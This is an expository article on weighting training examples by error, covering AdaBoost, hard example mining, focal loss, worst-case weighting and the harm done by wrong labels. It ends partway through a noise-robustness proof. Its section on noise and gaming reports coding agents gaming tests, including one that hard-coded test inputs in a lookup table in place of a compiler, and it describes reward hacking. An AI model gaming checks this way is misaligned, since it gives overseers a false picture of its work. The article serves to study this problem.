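# Training on the examples a model gets wrong: loss-based reweighting and hard example mining when the errors are noisy or gameable

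## What does it mean to weight training examples by the model's error?

Standard training procedures count every example equally. Loss-based reweighting methods instead measure how wrong the current model is on each example and give the examples with large errors more influence on the next update. Hard example mining is the extreme version, which trains mainly or only on the examples with the largest current error. AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s, builds a classifier in rounds and raises the weight of the examples that earlier rounds got wrong. Some recent methods for training language models by reinforcement learning likewise give extra weight to problems that the model usually fails.

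Hu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *When does loss-based prioritization fail?*, describe the intuition behind such methods, which is that the model has already learned the examples with a low error, so training on them again has little value. The intuition holds only if a large error marks something that the model still has to learn. But the measured error can be wrong if someone recorded the wrong answer or a checking program accepts work that it should reject. The central question is therefore when a large measured error justifies a large weight.

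### From an average to a weighted average

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a recorded answer, its label. An image classifier, for instance, takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each possible class. A loss function then turns the output and the label into one number that is small when they agree. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over all $N$ examples, where $f_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$:

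$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\theta)$$

Stochastic gradient descent does this in small steps. It draws a few examples at random, computes the gradient of their loss (the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest) and moves the parameters the opposite way. Because every example is equally likely to be drawn, the gradient of a random batch equals, on average, the gradient of $L$.

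Reweighting replaces the common factor $1/N$ with a separate weight for each example. In the notation of Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, training then minimises

$$L_w(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i(\theta), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

The weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would push the model to increase its loss on that example, which tends to make training unstable. If the weights sum to one, a weight above $1/N$ upweights an example and a weight below $1/N$ downweights it.

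Suppose a training set has four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6. Uniform training gives each example a weight of 0.25. Weighting in proportion to the loss gives them weights of 0.025, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.9, so the fourth example dominates the update. This is useful if the fourth example is a correctly labelled photograph taken from an odd angle, but harmful if its label is wrong.

Researchers have used the loss to weight examples in opposite ways. Ren and colleagues point out that methods for noisy labels prefer examples with a small loss, because their labels are more likely to be right, while methods for unbalanced data prefer examples with a large loss, because they more often belong to an underrepresented class. Focal loss, used in object detection, favors large losses by smoothly increasing the weight of poorly predicted examples. Self-paced learning favors small losses by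 ignoring examples whose loss exceeds a threshold, which rises as training proceeds.

Zhou and Wu derive both rules from one formula in *Which Samples Should be Learned First*. The best weight for an example of difficulty $d$ is proportional to $p_{\mathrm{opt}}(d)/p_{\mathrm{tr}}(d)$, the share of such examples the training set should have divided by the share it does have. Hard examples therefore get more weight when the set has too few of them and less when it has too many. Using the formula requires knowing the right mix of difficulties, and Ren and colleagues argue that the problem is ill-defined without an unbiased test set to define that mix. It also requires a measure of difficulty, which most methods estimate from the loss or the predicted probability, so they count a mislabeled example as difficult.

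### Weighting an example and sampling it more often

A training procedure can also weight examples by changing how often it draws them, without changing their losses. If it draws example $i$ with probability $w_i$, the expected gradient is $\sum_i w_i \nabla f_i(\theta)$, which is the gradient of the weighted objective. In the set of four, a procedure can draw the fourth example 90% of the time, or it can draw uniformly and multiply that example's gradient by 3.6. The example's average contribution to the update is the same either way, since $0.25 \times 3.6 = 0.9$.

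Individual updates can still behave very differently under reweighting and resampling. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, studied a population in which 60% of the members belong to a group that makes up only 10% of the data. Reweighting multiplies each gradient from that group by six, while resampling draws from the group 60% of the time and leaves the gradients at normal size. In a one-parameter problem with two minima, the reweighted run started next to the better minimum and ended up at the worse one after a few steps, because the rare steps that are six times the normal size can overshoot. The resampled run stayed near the better minimum. An and colleagues proved this for deliberately simple losses and saw the same advantage for resampling in experiments on regression, classification and off-policy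 prediction (estimating the value of one course of action from data gathered under another). The choice of method therefore affects the stability of training but not which examples deserve influence, so the word "weight" can cover both.

### Importance sampling and changes to the objective

Like error-based weighting, importance sampling can draw high-error examples more often, but it then rescales the gradients to cancel the effect of the uneven sampling on their expected value. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (Kutsuna, 2025) describes a procedure that draws example $i$ with probability $p_i$ and multiplies its gradient by $(1/N)/p_i$. The fourth example above would be drawn nine times in ten, with its gradient multiplied by 0.28, and the first would be drawn one time in forty, with its gradient multiplied by 10. For any choice of positive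 probabilities, the expected gradient is that of the plain average.

Changing how often each example is sampled affects the variance of the gradient, and with it the speed of training. The variance is lowest when the sampling probability is proportional to the length of an example's gradient, a result that Kutsuna takes from earlier work. Computing that length for every example takes a lot of computation, so some methods use the loss as a rough substitute. *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, a 2018 paper on importance sampling, shows that a small loss implies a small gradient, but that large losses correlate poorly with gradient length. The paper conjectures that sampling by loss reduces the variance only once most examples have a loss near zero.

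This scheme may draw a mislabeled example often and waste computation on it, but the example's average effect on the model is no greater than under uniform training.

*Ordered SGD* (Kawaguchi and Lu, 2019) deliberately leaves the correction out. It draws a random batch, keeps the $q$ examples with the largest loss and updates the model on those alone. Kawaguchi and Lu proved that this minimises a different objective, in which an example's weight depends on its rank by loss among all examples. When the batch is the whole training set, the objective is the average of the $q$ largest losses, or the single largest loss if $q = 1$. This can help, as in one synthetic test where 40 points formed two small inner rings and 960 formed two outer ones. Training on the average loss largely missed the inner rings, and the ordered method captured them better. However, Kawaguchi and Lu describe small clusters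 as informative on the condition that they are not outliers or by-products of noise.

The correction for uneven sampling can also be partial. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) trained game-playing agents on stored past experience and replayed moments more often when they had a large temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the value implied by the next reward and prediction. They multiplied each update by $(1/(N p_i))^{\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of stored moments and $p_i$ is the probability of replaying moment $i$. The factor cancels the uneven sampling when $\beta = 1$, has no effect when $\beta = 0$, and leaves part of the change to the objective in place at values in between. They started $\beta$ at 0.4 or 0.5 and reached 1 only at the end of training, because they hypothesized that a small bias does little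 harm while the agent is still changing quickly. They also warned that the temporal-difference error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

### Four causes of a high loss

A correctly labelled example may be hard but learnable, meaning the model gets it wrong now but would get it right after more training. An example may also be rare, such as an emergency vehicle in a set of ordinary traffic scenes, so the model has seen too few like it. Or it may be mislabelled, like the photograph of a crab labelled "lobster" in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025). Finally, the input may not determine the answer. If the input is a picture of a fair coin before it is tossed and the label is the result, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the average cross-entropy on new tosses cannot fall below 0.69 however long the model trains.

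Extra training helps only on hard and rare examples. It does harm on mislabeled ones, because the measured loss falls as the model moves away from the truth. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) describe this distinction in terms of uncertainty in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*. Error on atypical examples is reducible, since more data of the same kind would lower it, but error on corrupted examples is not.

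*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) argues that an outlier with unusual features is less worth learning, even when its label is right, because few inputs like it will appear at test time. This follows if the aim is a low average loss on typical data, but a developer who needs a driving system to recognise ambulances would give rare examples more weight.

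The loss alone is not enough to identify its cause. D'souza and colleagues built training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, with 20% examples with shuffled labels, 20% atypical examples and 60% typical ones. They ranked the examples by the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. Without data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), the atypical and mislabelled examples overlapped more in the ranking as training went on, and by the end it could not separate them.

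How often a persistent error means a wrong label depends on the dataset, but the share can be large. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard image benchmark whose labels people have since rechecked. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one common classifier got wrong and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Of those 1,892 images, a further 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were the hard images such a search is meant to find, with one object and a correct label. A second, independent relabelling put the share of wrong labels in this group at 69%. The classifiers had not trained on these images, so the figures do not carry over directly to training losses, but they show that stricter selection by failure can raise the share of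 wrong labels.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee a correct label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) notes that a network that has memorised a wrong label predicts it and gives it a small loss. Systematic labelling mistakes can also get a small loss, even when the network hasn't memorised individual examples. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of 400,000 labelled documents, found that unclear category boundaries had produced frequent errors in a consistent direction. A model trained on those labels learned the mistaken convention and predicted it confidently.

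### Three error signals

An error signal is the number used to score one example during training. The oldest kind is the loss against a label, which is unreliable when the label is wrong.

Training on preferences instead uses comparisons, in which a person or another model records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The model being trained scores each response, and the preference margin is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. A common loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. It is about 0.13 at a margin of 2 and about 2.13 at a margin of −2. A negative margin means that the model gave the recorded loser a higher score. The model's scores may be wrong, or the annotator may have picked the worse response.

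In reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, a verifier accepts or rejects each answer that the policy (the model under training) produces. The verifier may be a program that compares a final number with a stored solution, a suite of software tests or a second model. Each verdict is only yes or no, so methods often estimate a problem's difficulty by sampling several answers and computing the pass rate, the share that the verifier accepts. If it accepts two answers out of sixteen, the pass rate is 12.5% and the problem looks hard. Verifier errors distort this estimate, since a false rejection of a correct answer makes the problem look harder than it is and a false acceptance of a wrong answer makes it look easier.

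### Noise and gaming

Noise is error in the signal that does not depend on what the model does. For example, if someone labelling handwritten digits sees a 7 and types 4, the label stays 4 throughout training, whatever the model predicts. Noise doesn't have to be random, so the mistaken conventions in the document dataset also count.

Gaming is a change in the model's behaviour that changes its measured error without a matching change in true quality. For example, a program can pass its tests without solving the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents written specifications and a visible set of tests, and kept back further tests that combined the same features. One agent, asked for a compiler, produced a 2,900-line lookup table that memorised the test inputs. The paper measures such behaviour as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the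 hidden ones. The agents revised code without any update to their parameters, but the same tests could serve as the verifier in reinforcement learning, where gaming is called reward hacking. Reward hacking requires no intent, because training strengthens whatever behaviour the verifier accepts, including behaviour that the policy first produced by accident.

A faulty verifier can introduce noise or allow gaming, depending on the fault. If it accepts one wrong answer in twenty at random, the errors are noise, because the policy cannot exploit them by changing its behaviour. If it accepts any answer that contains the correct number somewhere in the text, the policy can game it by listing many numbers to raise its pass rate.

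Wrong labels and gaming push error-based weights in different directions. An example with a wrong label keeps a high loss until the model memorises it, so the method keeps giving it a large weight. Successful gaming lowers the measured error, so the method reduces the weight of a task that the model still cannot do.

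## How do boosting and hard example mining set the weights?

How much weight a wrong label can get depends on the rule that turns errors into weights. One of the oldest rules comes from boosting, which combines many inaccurate classifiers into an accurate one. As Schapire recounts in *Advances in Boosting* (2013), Kearns and Valiant asked whether an algorithm that barely beats random guessing could be turned into one of any desired accuracy, and Schapire proved in 1989 that it could. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) describes his construction. It trained a second classifier on a sample that the first got half wrong, trained a third on examples where the first two disagreed, and then took a majority vote of the three.

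Freund's later method, boost-by-majority, was more efficient but required knowing in advance how much better than guessing the weak classifiers would be. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1995), removed that requirement by measuring each classifier's error during training.

### AdaBoost step by step

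AdaBoost needs a weak learner, meaning any procedure that takes a weighted training set and returns a simple classifier $h$. A decision stump, for instance, makes a single test, such as whether a caller's sentence contains a certain word. Each label $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and so is each prediction $h(x_i)$. All $N$ examples start with weight $1/N$, and each round then has four steps:

1. Train a weak classifier $h$ on the current weights.
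2. Add up the weights of the examples that $h$ gets wrong. The sum is the weighted error $e$.
3. Give $h$ a vote of $a = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$.
4. Multiply the weight of every misclassified example by $\exp(a)$ and the weight of every other example by $\exp(-a)$, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

The final classifier adds up the votes, $F(x) = \sum_t a_t h_t(x)$, and predicts the sign of the total. A weak classifier with an error of 0.5 gets a vote of 0, and one with an error of 0.1 gets a vote of 1.10.

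Suppose there are ten equally weighted examples and the first classifier gets three wrong. Then $e = 0.3$ and $a = 0.42$, so the weights of the three mistakes are multiplied by 1.53 and those of the other seven by 0.65. After rescaling, each mistake has a weight of 0.167 and each other example 0.071. The three mistakes now hold half the total weight. After every update, the latest classifier's mistakes hold half the weight, whatever its error was. The first classifier would do no better than chance on the new weights, so the weak learner has to find a different one.

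Suppose the second classifier misclassifies only one example, which is one of those three. The classifier's weighted error is 0.167, so its vote is 0.80. After two rounds, the example that both classifiers missed has a weight of 0.5, five times its starting weight. The combined vote gets the other nine right.

### The bound on training error

Freund and Schapire proved an upper limit on the share of training examples that the final classifier gets wrong. With $e_t$ for the weighted error in round $t$, the limit is:

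$$\frac{\text{mistakes}}{N} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(-y_i F(x_i)) \;=\; \prod_t 2\sqrt{e_t(1-e_t)} \;\le\; \exp\Big(-2\sum_t \big(\tfrac{1}{2}-e_t\big)^2\Big)$$

The first inequality holds because $y_iF(x_i)$ is zero or negative whenever the vote is wrong, so each mistake adds at least one to the sum. The equality comes from the rescaling in step 4. Before rescaling, the weights in round $t$ sum to $2\sqrt{e_t(1-e_t)}$, and the product of these sums over all rounds equals the average of the exponentials. In the ten-case example, the two factors are 0.917 and 0.745, so the upper bound on the training error after two rounds is 68%, while the actual error is 10%.

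The limit on training error is loose at first but shrinks exponentially. If every weak classifier has a weighted error of at most 40%, the limit is at most $\exp(-0.02\,T)$ after $T$ rounds. It falls below one in a thousand by round 346, so the combined classifier then makes no mistakes on a training set of 1,000 examples.

This guarantee explains much of the appeal of upweighting. If the weights never changed, a deterministic weak learner would return the same classifier every round, and adding copies to the vote would change nothing. AdaBoost shifts weight to the mistakes, so each new classifier corrects some of what the earlier ones got wrong.

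Friedman and colleagues observed that AdaBoost's test error often falls and then levels off as more classifiers join the vote, although one might expect it to rise. Schapire cites a partial explanation: AdaBoost tends to keep increasing the margins $y_iF(x_i)$, which measure how confidently the vote supports each label, and test error has upper bounds that depend on these margins and not on the number of rounds.

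In one demonstration, Friedman and colleagues used 2,000 simulated points in ten dimensions, with labels completely determined by the inputs. In such data, every persistent mistake means the model has more to learn. But the bound on training error applies to the recorded labels, whether or not they are correct. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a classifier with zero training error reproduces all 50, which is one reason AdaBoost does badly on noisy data.

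### Descent on an exponential loss

The middle term of the bound, the average of $\exp(-y_iF(x_i))$, is called the exponential loss, and AdaBoost can be derived from it alone. Mukherjee, Rudin and Schapire (2011) give the derivation in *The Rate of Convergence of AdaBoost*, treating each possible weak classifier as a coordinate and its total vote as the position along that coordinate. Coordinate descent lowers a function by moving along one coordinate at a time, usually the one with the steepest slope.

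The slope of the exponential loss along the coordinate of classifier $h$ is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(-y_iF(x_i))\;y_i h(x_i)$$

AdaBoost's weights are these same exponentials, rescaled to sum to one, so the slope is proportional to $-(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the classifier's weighted error. Among classifiers that beat guessing, the slope is steepest for the one with the smallest weighted error, which is the one the weak learner searches for.

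Moving a distance $a$ along that coordinate multiplies the loss by $(1-e)\exp(-a) + e\exp(a)$. This factor is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at AdaBoost's vote, $a = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$. The loss is then multiplied by $2\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, the factor that appears in the bound.

So the choice of loss determines the weights. Schapire describes a version of AdaBoost for the logistic loss, $\ln(1+\exp(-y_iF(x_i)))$, where the only change is that the weights become proportional to $1/(1+\exp(y_iF(x_i)))$. An example with a margin of −5 gets 148 times the weight of an example on the boundary under the exponential loss, but less than twice the weight under the logistic loss. Friedman and colleagues showed that, up to a rescaling of the score, the two losses agree to second order near the boundary and have the same ideal solution. They differ most on examples the classifier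 gets badly wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues also studied training sets that the weak classifiers cannot fit perfectly. They proved that such a set divides into one group of examples whose loss can go to zero and another whose examples always keep some loss and stay close to the decision boundary. Because AdaBoost's weights are proportional to the exponential loss, the second group's share of the total weight approaches one. Two identical inputs with opposite labels would both belong to this group, because no classifier can get both right.

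### Hard negative mining in object detection

An object detector has to find every car or person in a photograph and draw a box around it. Early detectors ran a classifier on a window that slid across the image, and most windows contained only background. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, report up to 100,000 background examples for each object. Most of this background is easy to classify, like plain sky, but some resembles an object and causes false alarms.

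Sung and Poggio trained face detectors in rounds in the mid-1990s. They started with all the faces and a small random set of background examples, trained a detector, ran it on more images, added its false alarms to the background set and trained again. Researchers now call this hard negative mining. Dalal and Triggs used it for pedestrian detection.

For support vector machines, mining only saves computation. A support vector machine has zero loss on any example it classifies correctly by more than a fixed margin, so leaving such examples out does not change the best solution. Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that a procedure that drops these easy examples and adds ones that violate the margin reaches the solution for the whole dataset. For neural networks and boosted trees, developers usually mined only once, without such a proof. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so leaving out easy examples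 changes what the network minimises.

Detector training also treats every unmarked region as background. If an annotator forgot to mark a pedestrian, a good detector will report one there, and hard negative mining will add that correct detection to the training set as a negative example.

### Online hard example mining

By 2015 the leading detectors were neural networks trained in hundreds of thousands of small steps, and stopping to search the dataset for false alarms would have slowed training greatly. Shrivastava and colleagues moved the search inside each step, using Fast R-CNN, a detector that classifies about 2,000 candidate regions per image. In standard training, each step draws 64 regions at random from each of two images, with a quarter of the draws reserved for objects.

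Online hard example mining computes the loss on every candidate region. Overlapping regions tend to have similar losses, so it removes any region that largely overlaps one with a larger loss. It then keeps the 64 remaining regions with the largest loss in each image, and only these contribute to the gradient. It also drops the fixed quota of objects, because the loss on a neglected class would rise until its regions were selected again.

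The standard score for detectors is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the objects without raising false alarms. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, hard example mining raised the mean score from 67.2 to 69.9 on the 2007 images and from 65.7 to 69.8 on the 2012 images. On the larger COCO benchmark, it raised the score from 19.7 to 22.6. The extra loss computations increased the time per training step from 0.57 to 1.00 seconds for the larger of the two networks tested.

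The gains varied by class. On the 2007 images, the score for bottles rose from 37.8 to 46.5 and the score for television monitors from 68.1 to 75.9, but the score for aeroplanes fell from 74.6 to 71.2. Shrivastava and colleagues did not explain why some classes gained much more than others. Later methods such as Selective Backprop apply similar selection to whole training examples in large networks.

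### Focal loss

Mining gives most examples a weight of zero. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) keeps every example and smoothly reduces the weight of the easy ones. They wanted to train one-stage detectors, which skip the selection of candidate regions and classify about 100,000 locations in every image, so background can outnumber objects by 1,000 to 1.

If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, focal loss is

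$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

With $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, the setting that worked best, the factor $(1-p)^2$ is 0.01 when the model gives the correct class a probability $p$ of 0.9, 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, and 0.81 when $p$ is 0.1. Suppose an image has one object with $p = 0.1$ and 1,000 background locations with $p = 0.9$. Under cross-entropy, the object has a loss of 2.3 and the background locations have a total loss of 105, which is 98% of the loss even though the model already classifies every background location correctly. Under focal loss, the totals are 1.9 for the object and 1.1 for the background.

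On COCO, cross-entropy with a tuned constant weight for each class reached an average precision of 31.1, and focal loss reached 34.0. In a separate comparison with a larger network, focal loss scored 36.0 and the best of several versions of online hard example mining scored 32.8. The exact formula mattered little, since another loss that also reduced the weight of easy examples reached 33.9. Reducing their weight even more, with $\gamma = 5$, lowered focal loss's score to 32.2.

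Lin and colleagues also gave each class a constant weight. Under cross-entropy, the best weights were 0.75 for objects and 0.25 for background. With $\gamma = 2$, the best weights were reversed, because weighting by difficulty had already dealt with the imbalance.

The detection experiments support using focal loss when easy background examples far outnumber objects, but Lin and colleagues did not test it with deliberately corrupted labels.

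### Weighting for the worst case

Zhou and Wu's formula for weighting examples by difficulty, described earlier, requires knowing the right mix of easy and hard examples. Distributionally robust optimisation avoids this requirement by considering mixes reasonably close to the data and assuming the one on which the model does worst.

Let $q_i$ be the share of example $i$ in the assumed mix, with all shares summing to one. A common measure of how far the mix is from uniform is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i q_i \ln(Nq_i)$, which is zero when every share is $1/N$. The worst-case loss is then

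$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i f_i(\theta)\;-\;\tau\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\ln(Nq_i)$$

where $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from uniform. Raising $q_i$ slightly gains $f_i$ and costs $\tau(\ln(Nq_i)+1)$ per unit of share. At the maximum, the net gain must be the same for every example, since otherwise moving some share from one to another would increase the total. So $f_i - \tau\ln(Nq_i)$ is constant, which gives

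$$q_i \propto \exp(f_i/\tau)$$

Putting these shares back into the formula gives $\tau\ln\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \exp(f_i/\tau)\big)$, which approaches the plain average as $\tau$ grows and the largest single loss as $\tau$ goes to zero. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) studies this loss with $t = 1/\tau$. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) proves that the gradient of a worst-case loss of this kind is the average of the examples' gradients weighted by $q_i$. A training procedure can therefore minimise the worst-case loss by sampling each example with probability $q_i$.

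Capping each share $q_i$ at $1/k$ gives a different rule. The least favourable mix then puts $1/k$ on each of the $k$ largest losses and nothing on the rest, so the worst-case loss is the average of those $k$ losses. *Learning with Average Top-k Loss* (Fan, Lyu and colleagues, 2017) proposes this quantity as a compromise between the average loss and the maximum loss. The table shows both rules for the four losses used earlier, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 3.6.

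| Rule | Weight at loss 0.1 (each of two) | Weight at loss 0.2 | Weight at loss 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL penalty, $\tau = 10$ | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| KL penalty, $\tau = 1$ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Cap of 0.5 per example ($k = 2$) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Online hard example mining roughly follows the capped rule, applied to the regions of one image at a time. AdaBoost matches the exponential rule exactly. If a score with margin $m$ represents the probability $p = 1/(1+\exp(-m))$, the cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, and with $\tau = 1$ its exponential weight is $1/p = 1+\exp(-m)$. The average of these weights is one plus AdaBoost's exponential loss, so lowering the exponential loss also lowers the worst-case cross-entropy. Focal loss follows the exponential rule less closely. Its factor rises with the loss, but it depends only on the example's own probability and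 never exceeds one.

The assumed mix can change how common each recorded example is, but not its label. If the labels are right, the least favourable mix is a population the model might really be used on, such as one with many more emergency vehicles. If some labels are wrong, the least favourable mix is full of wrong labels, and the model trains for a situation that will never occur.

### Cross-entropy already weights by error

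Even with equal weights, cross-entropy training gives mistakes more influence. Lin and colleagues show in their appendix that the derivative of $-\ln p$ with respect to the margin is $-(1-p)$. Each example therefore pushes on the model's score with strength $1-p$, the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1, the strength is 0.9, nine times the strength at a probability of 0.9. The logistic version of AdaBoost uses the same quantity as its weight.

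Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether this built-in weighting is enough. They reasoned that easy regions have small gradients, so a network trained on nearly all regions might concentrate on the hard ones by itself. For the larger network, they raised the number of regions per step from 128 random ones to 2,048 and retuned the learning rate, which improved the score on the 2007 images from 67.5 to 68.7. Training on the 128 hardest regions raised the score to 69.9, so using more regions without selecting them by loss achieved about half of that improvement.

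An explicit weight multiplies the push an example already gets from the loss. The next table gives the push under three losses, again taking $p = 1/(1+\exp(-m))$. The focal values include a term beyond the factor times $1-p$, because the factor itself depends on $p$ and so contributes to the derivative.

| Probability of recorded label | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | Exponential loss |
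|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 99 |

Focal loss mostly changes how much easy examples affect the model's update. Examples whose correct label has a probability of 0.9 have almost no effect, while an example at 0.01 has no more effect than one at 0.1. The exponential loss mostly changes the effect of hard examples, which grows without limit as the probability of the correct label falls.

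Focal loss and the exponential loss both give a wrong label that the model confidently contradicts more influence than cross-entropy does. If the model gives probability 0.9 to the labels of 1,000 correctly labeled examples and 0.01 to one wrong label, the wrong label contributes about 1% of the total gradient magnitude under cross-entropy, 27% under focal loss and 47% under the exponential loss.

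## Why do wrong labels draw so much weight in boosting?

Suppose 20 of 100 training examples have wrong labels, and the first weak classifier that AdaBoost trains is the true rule. Its predictions differ from the recorded labels on exactly those 20 examples, so its weighted error is 0.2 and its vote has a weight of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 4 \approx 0.69$. The update doubles the weight of each mislabeled example and halves the weight of each of the other 80. After rescaling, each mislabeled example has a weight of 0.025 and each correctly labeled one has a weight of 0.00625, so the 20 mislabeled examples hold half the total weight.

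That share would stay the same if the data were cleaner. With only one wrong label among the 100, the true rule has an error of 0.01, and the update gives that example half the total weight. In general, if a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, each wrong label gets $(1-\eta)/\eta$ times the weight of a correct one.

Any classifier that beats chance on the new weights must reproduce some of the wrong labels. Because each wrong label weighs as much as four correct ones, a classifier can miss up to three correct labels for every wrong one it reproduces and still beat chance. Suppose the second classifier reproduces 5 wrong labels and misses 10 correct ones. It disagrees with 25 recorded labels and gets 15 examples truly wrong, while the first classifier disagreed with 20 and got every example right. Its weighted error is still 0.44, so AdaBoost adds it with a vote of 0.13.

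One vote of 0.13 cannot overturn a vote of 0.69, so the combined prediction is still right everywhere. But the wrong labels now hold 54% of the weight, and later classifiers are also pushed to fit them. If the weak learner keeps beating chance by a fixed amount, the bound on training error guarantees that the combined vote will eventually reproduce all 20 wrong labels.

### Why the last classifier always ends at one half

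AdaBoost chooses the newest classifier's vote so that the slope of the exponential loss is zero. That slope is proportional to $1-2e$, where $e$ is the classifier's error under the updated weights, so $e$ must be one half.

Other losses lead to the same condition. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, describe a booster for a wide family of losses that chooses the vote for classifier $h$ so that

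$$\sum_i w_i\, y_i\, h(x_i) = 0$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ after the update. If $h$ only answers $+1$ or $-1$, its mistakes must hold exactly half the weight. With the logistic loss in the example above, the vote is 1.39 instead of 0.69, the weights are proportional to 0.8 and 0.2, and each wrong label again weighs four times as much as a correct one. The losses differ in later rounds, because only the exponential weights can grow without limit.

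A booster cannot drop reweighting, because it needs a way to make the weak learner return new information. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) describes an unhelpful weak learner that classifies the same small set of examples correctly every time and guesses on the rest. This learner beats chance as long as that set keeps enough weight, so the booster has to move weight away from examples that earlier classifiers got right. Mislabeled examples are then among those that gain weight.

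### Boosted decision trees with corrupted labels

Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured the damage from wrong labels on real datasets. He compared AdaBoost with bagging, growing the trees with C4.5, a standard decision-tree program. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set and counts every tree's vote equally, so the errors of earlier trees have no effect on later ones.

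On 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost was significantly better than bagging on 8 and worse on 1. Dietterich then changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to a random wrong class in nine datasets on which at least two of his methods had differed. The table shows the number of significant differences.

| Labels changed | AdaBoost against bagging | AdaBoost against a single tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 wins, 0 losses, 4 ties | 6 wins, 0 losses, 3 ties |
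| 5% | 1 win, 5 losses, 3 ties | 3 wins, 3 losses, 3 ties |
| 10% | 1 win, 6 losses, 2 ties | 2 wins, 3 losses, 4 ties |
| 20% | 0 wins, 6 losses, 3 ties | 3 wins, 6 losses, 0 ties |

Most of AdaBoost's reversal against bagging happened at 5% label noise. At 20%, AdaBoost with up to 100 trees was worse than a single tree on six of the nine datasets.

Dietterich corrupted the labels before splitting the data, so the test labels were noisy too. This raises every method's measured error but should not favour any one method. He also warned that the false positive rate of his significance test exceeds the nominal 5%, although chance alone is unlikely to explain the change from five wins to six losses.

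He tracked the weights on one dataset, "sick". The 560 corrupted examples made up a fifth of the 2,800 training examples, but their share of the total weight quickly settled at about one half, as in the example of 100. The true rule's weighted error equals the share of weight on wrong labels, so at that point the true rule scored about the same as random guessing. The individual boosted trees had error rates near 45% on the noisy test data, and AdaBoost went from the best method on this dataset to the worst.

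Bagging held up much better. Dietterich suggested, but did not test, that this was because each tree's random sample leaves out 36.8% of the examples on average, so a wrong label can distort only the trees whose samples include it.

### Four points that defeat every convex loss

Many researchers blamed these failures on the exponential loss and proposed boosters with losses that penalize badly misclassified examples less steeply. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, Long and Servedio (2008) asked whether changing the loss in this way could prevent the failures. They considered every smooth, convex loss $\varphi(m)$ of the margin $m$ that never increases with $m$, has a negative slope at $m = 0$ and approaches zero as $m$ grows. The exponential and logistic losses both meet these conditions.

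Their noise model, random classification noise, flips each label independently with the same probability $\eta$. They proved that for every such loss and every $\eta$ between 0 and ½, there is a dataset of four examples that the booster classifies perfectly when trained without noise but gets half wrong when trained with it.

Each example has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which also serve as the two weak classifiers. All four true labels are $+1$:

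- the large-margin point is at $(1, 0)$
- the puller is at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$
- two identical penalizers are at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$

Here $\gamma$ is a small positive number that depends on the loss and the noise rate. The first coordinate, $x_1$, is positive at all four points, so its sign alone classifies them correctly.

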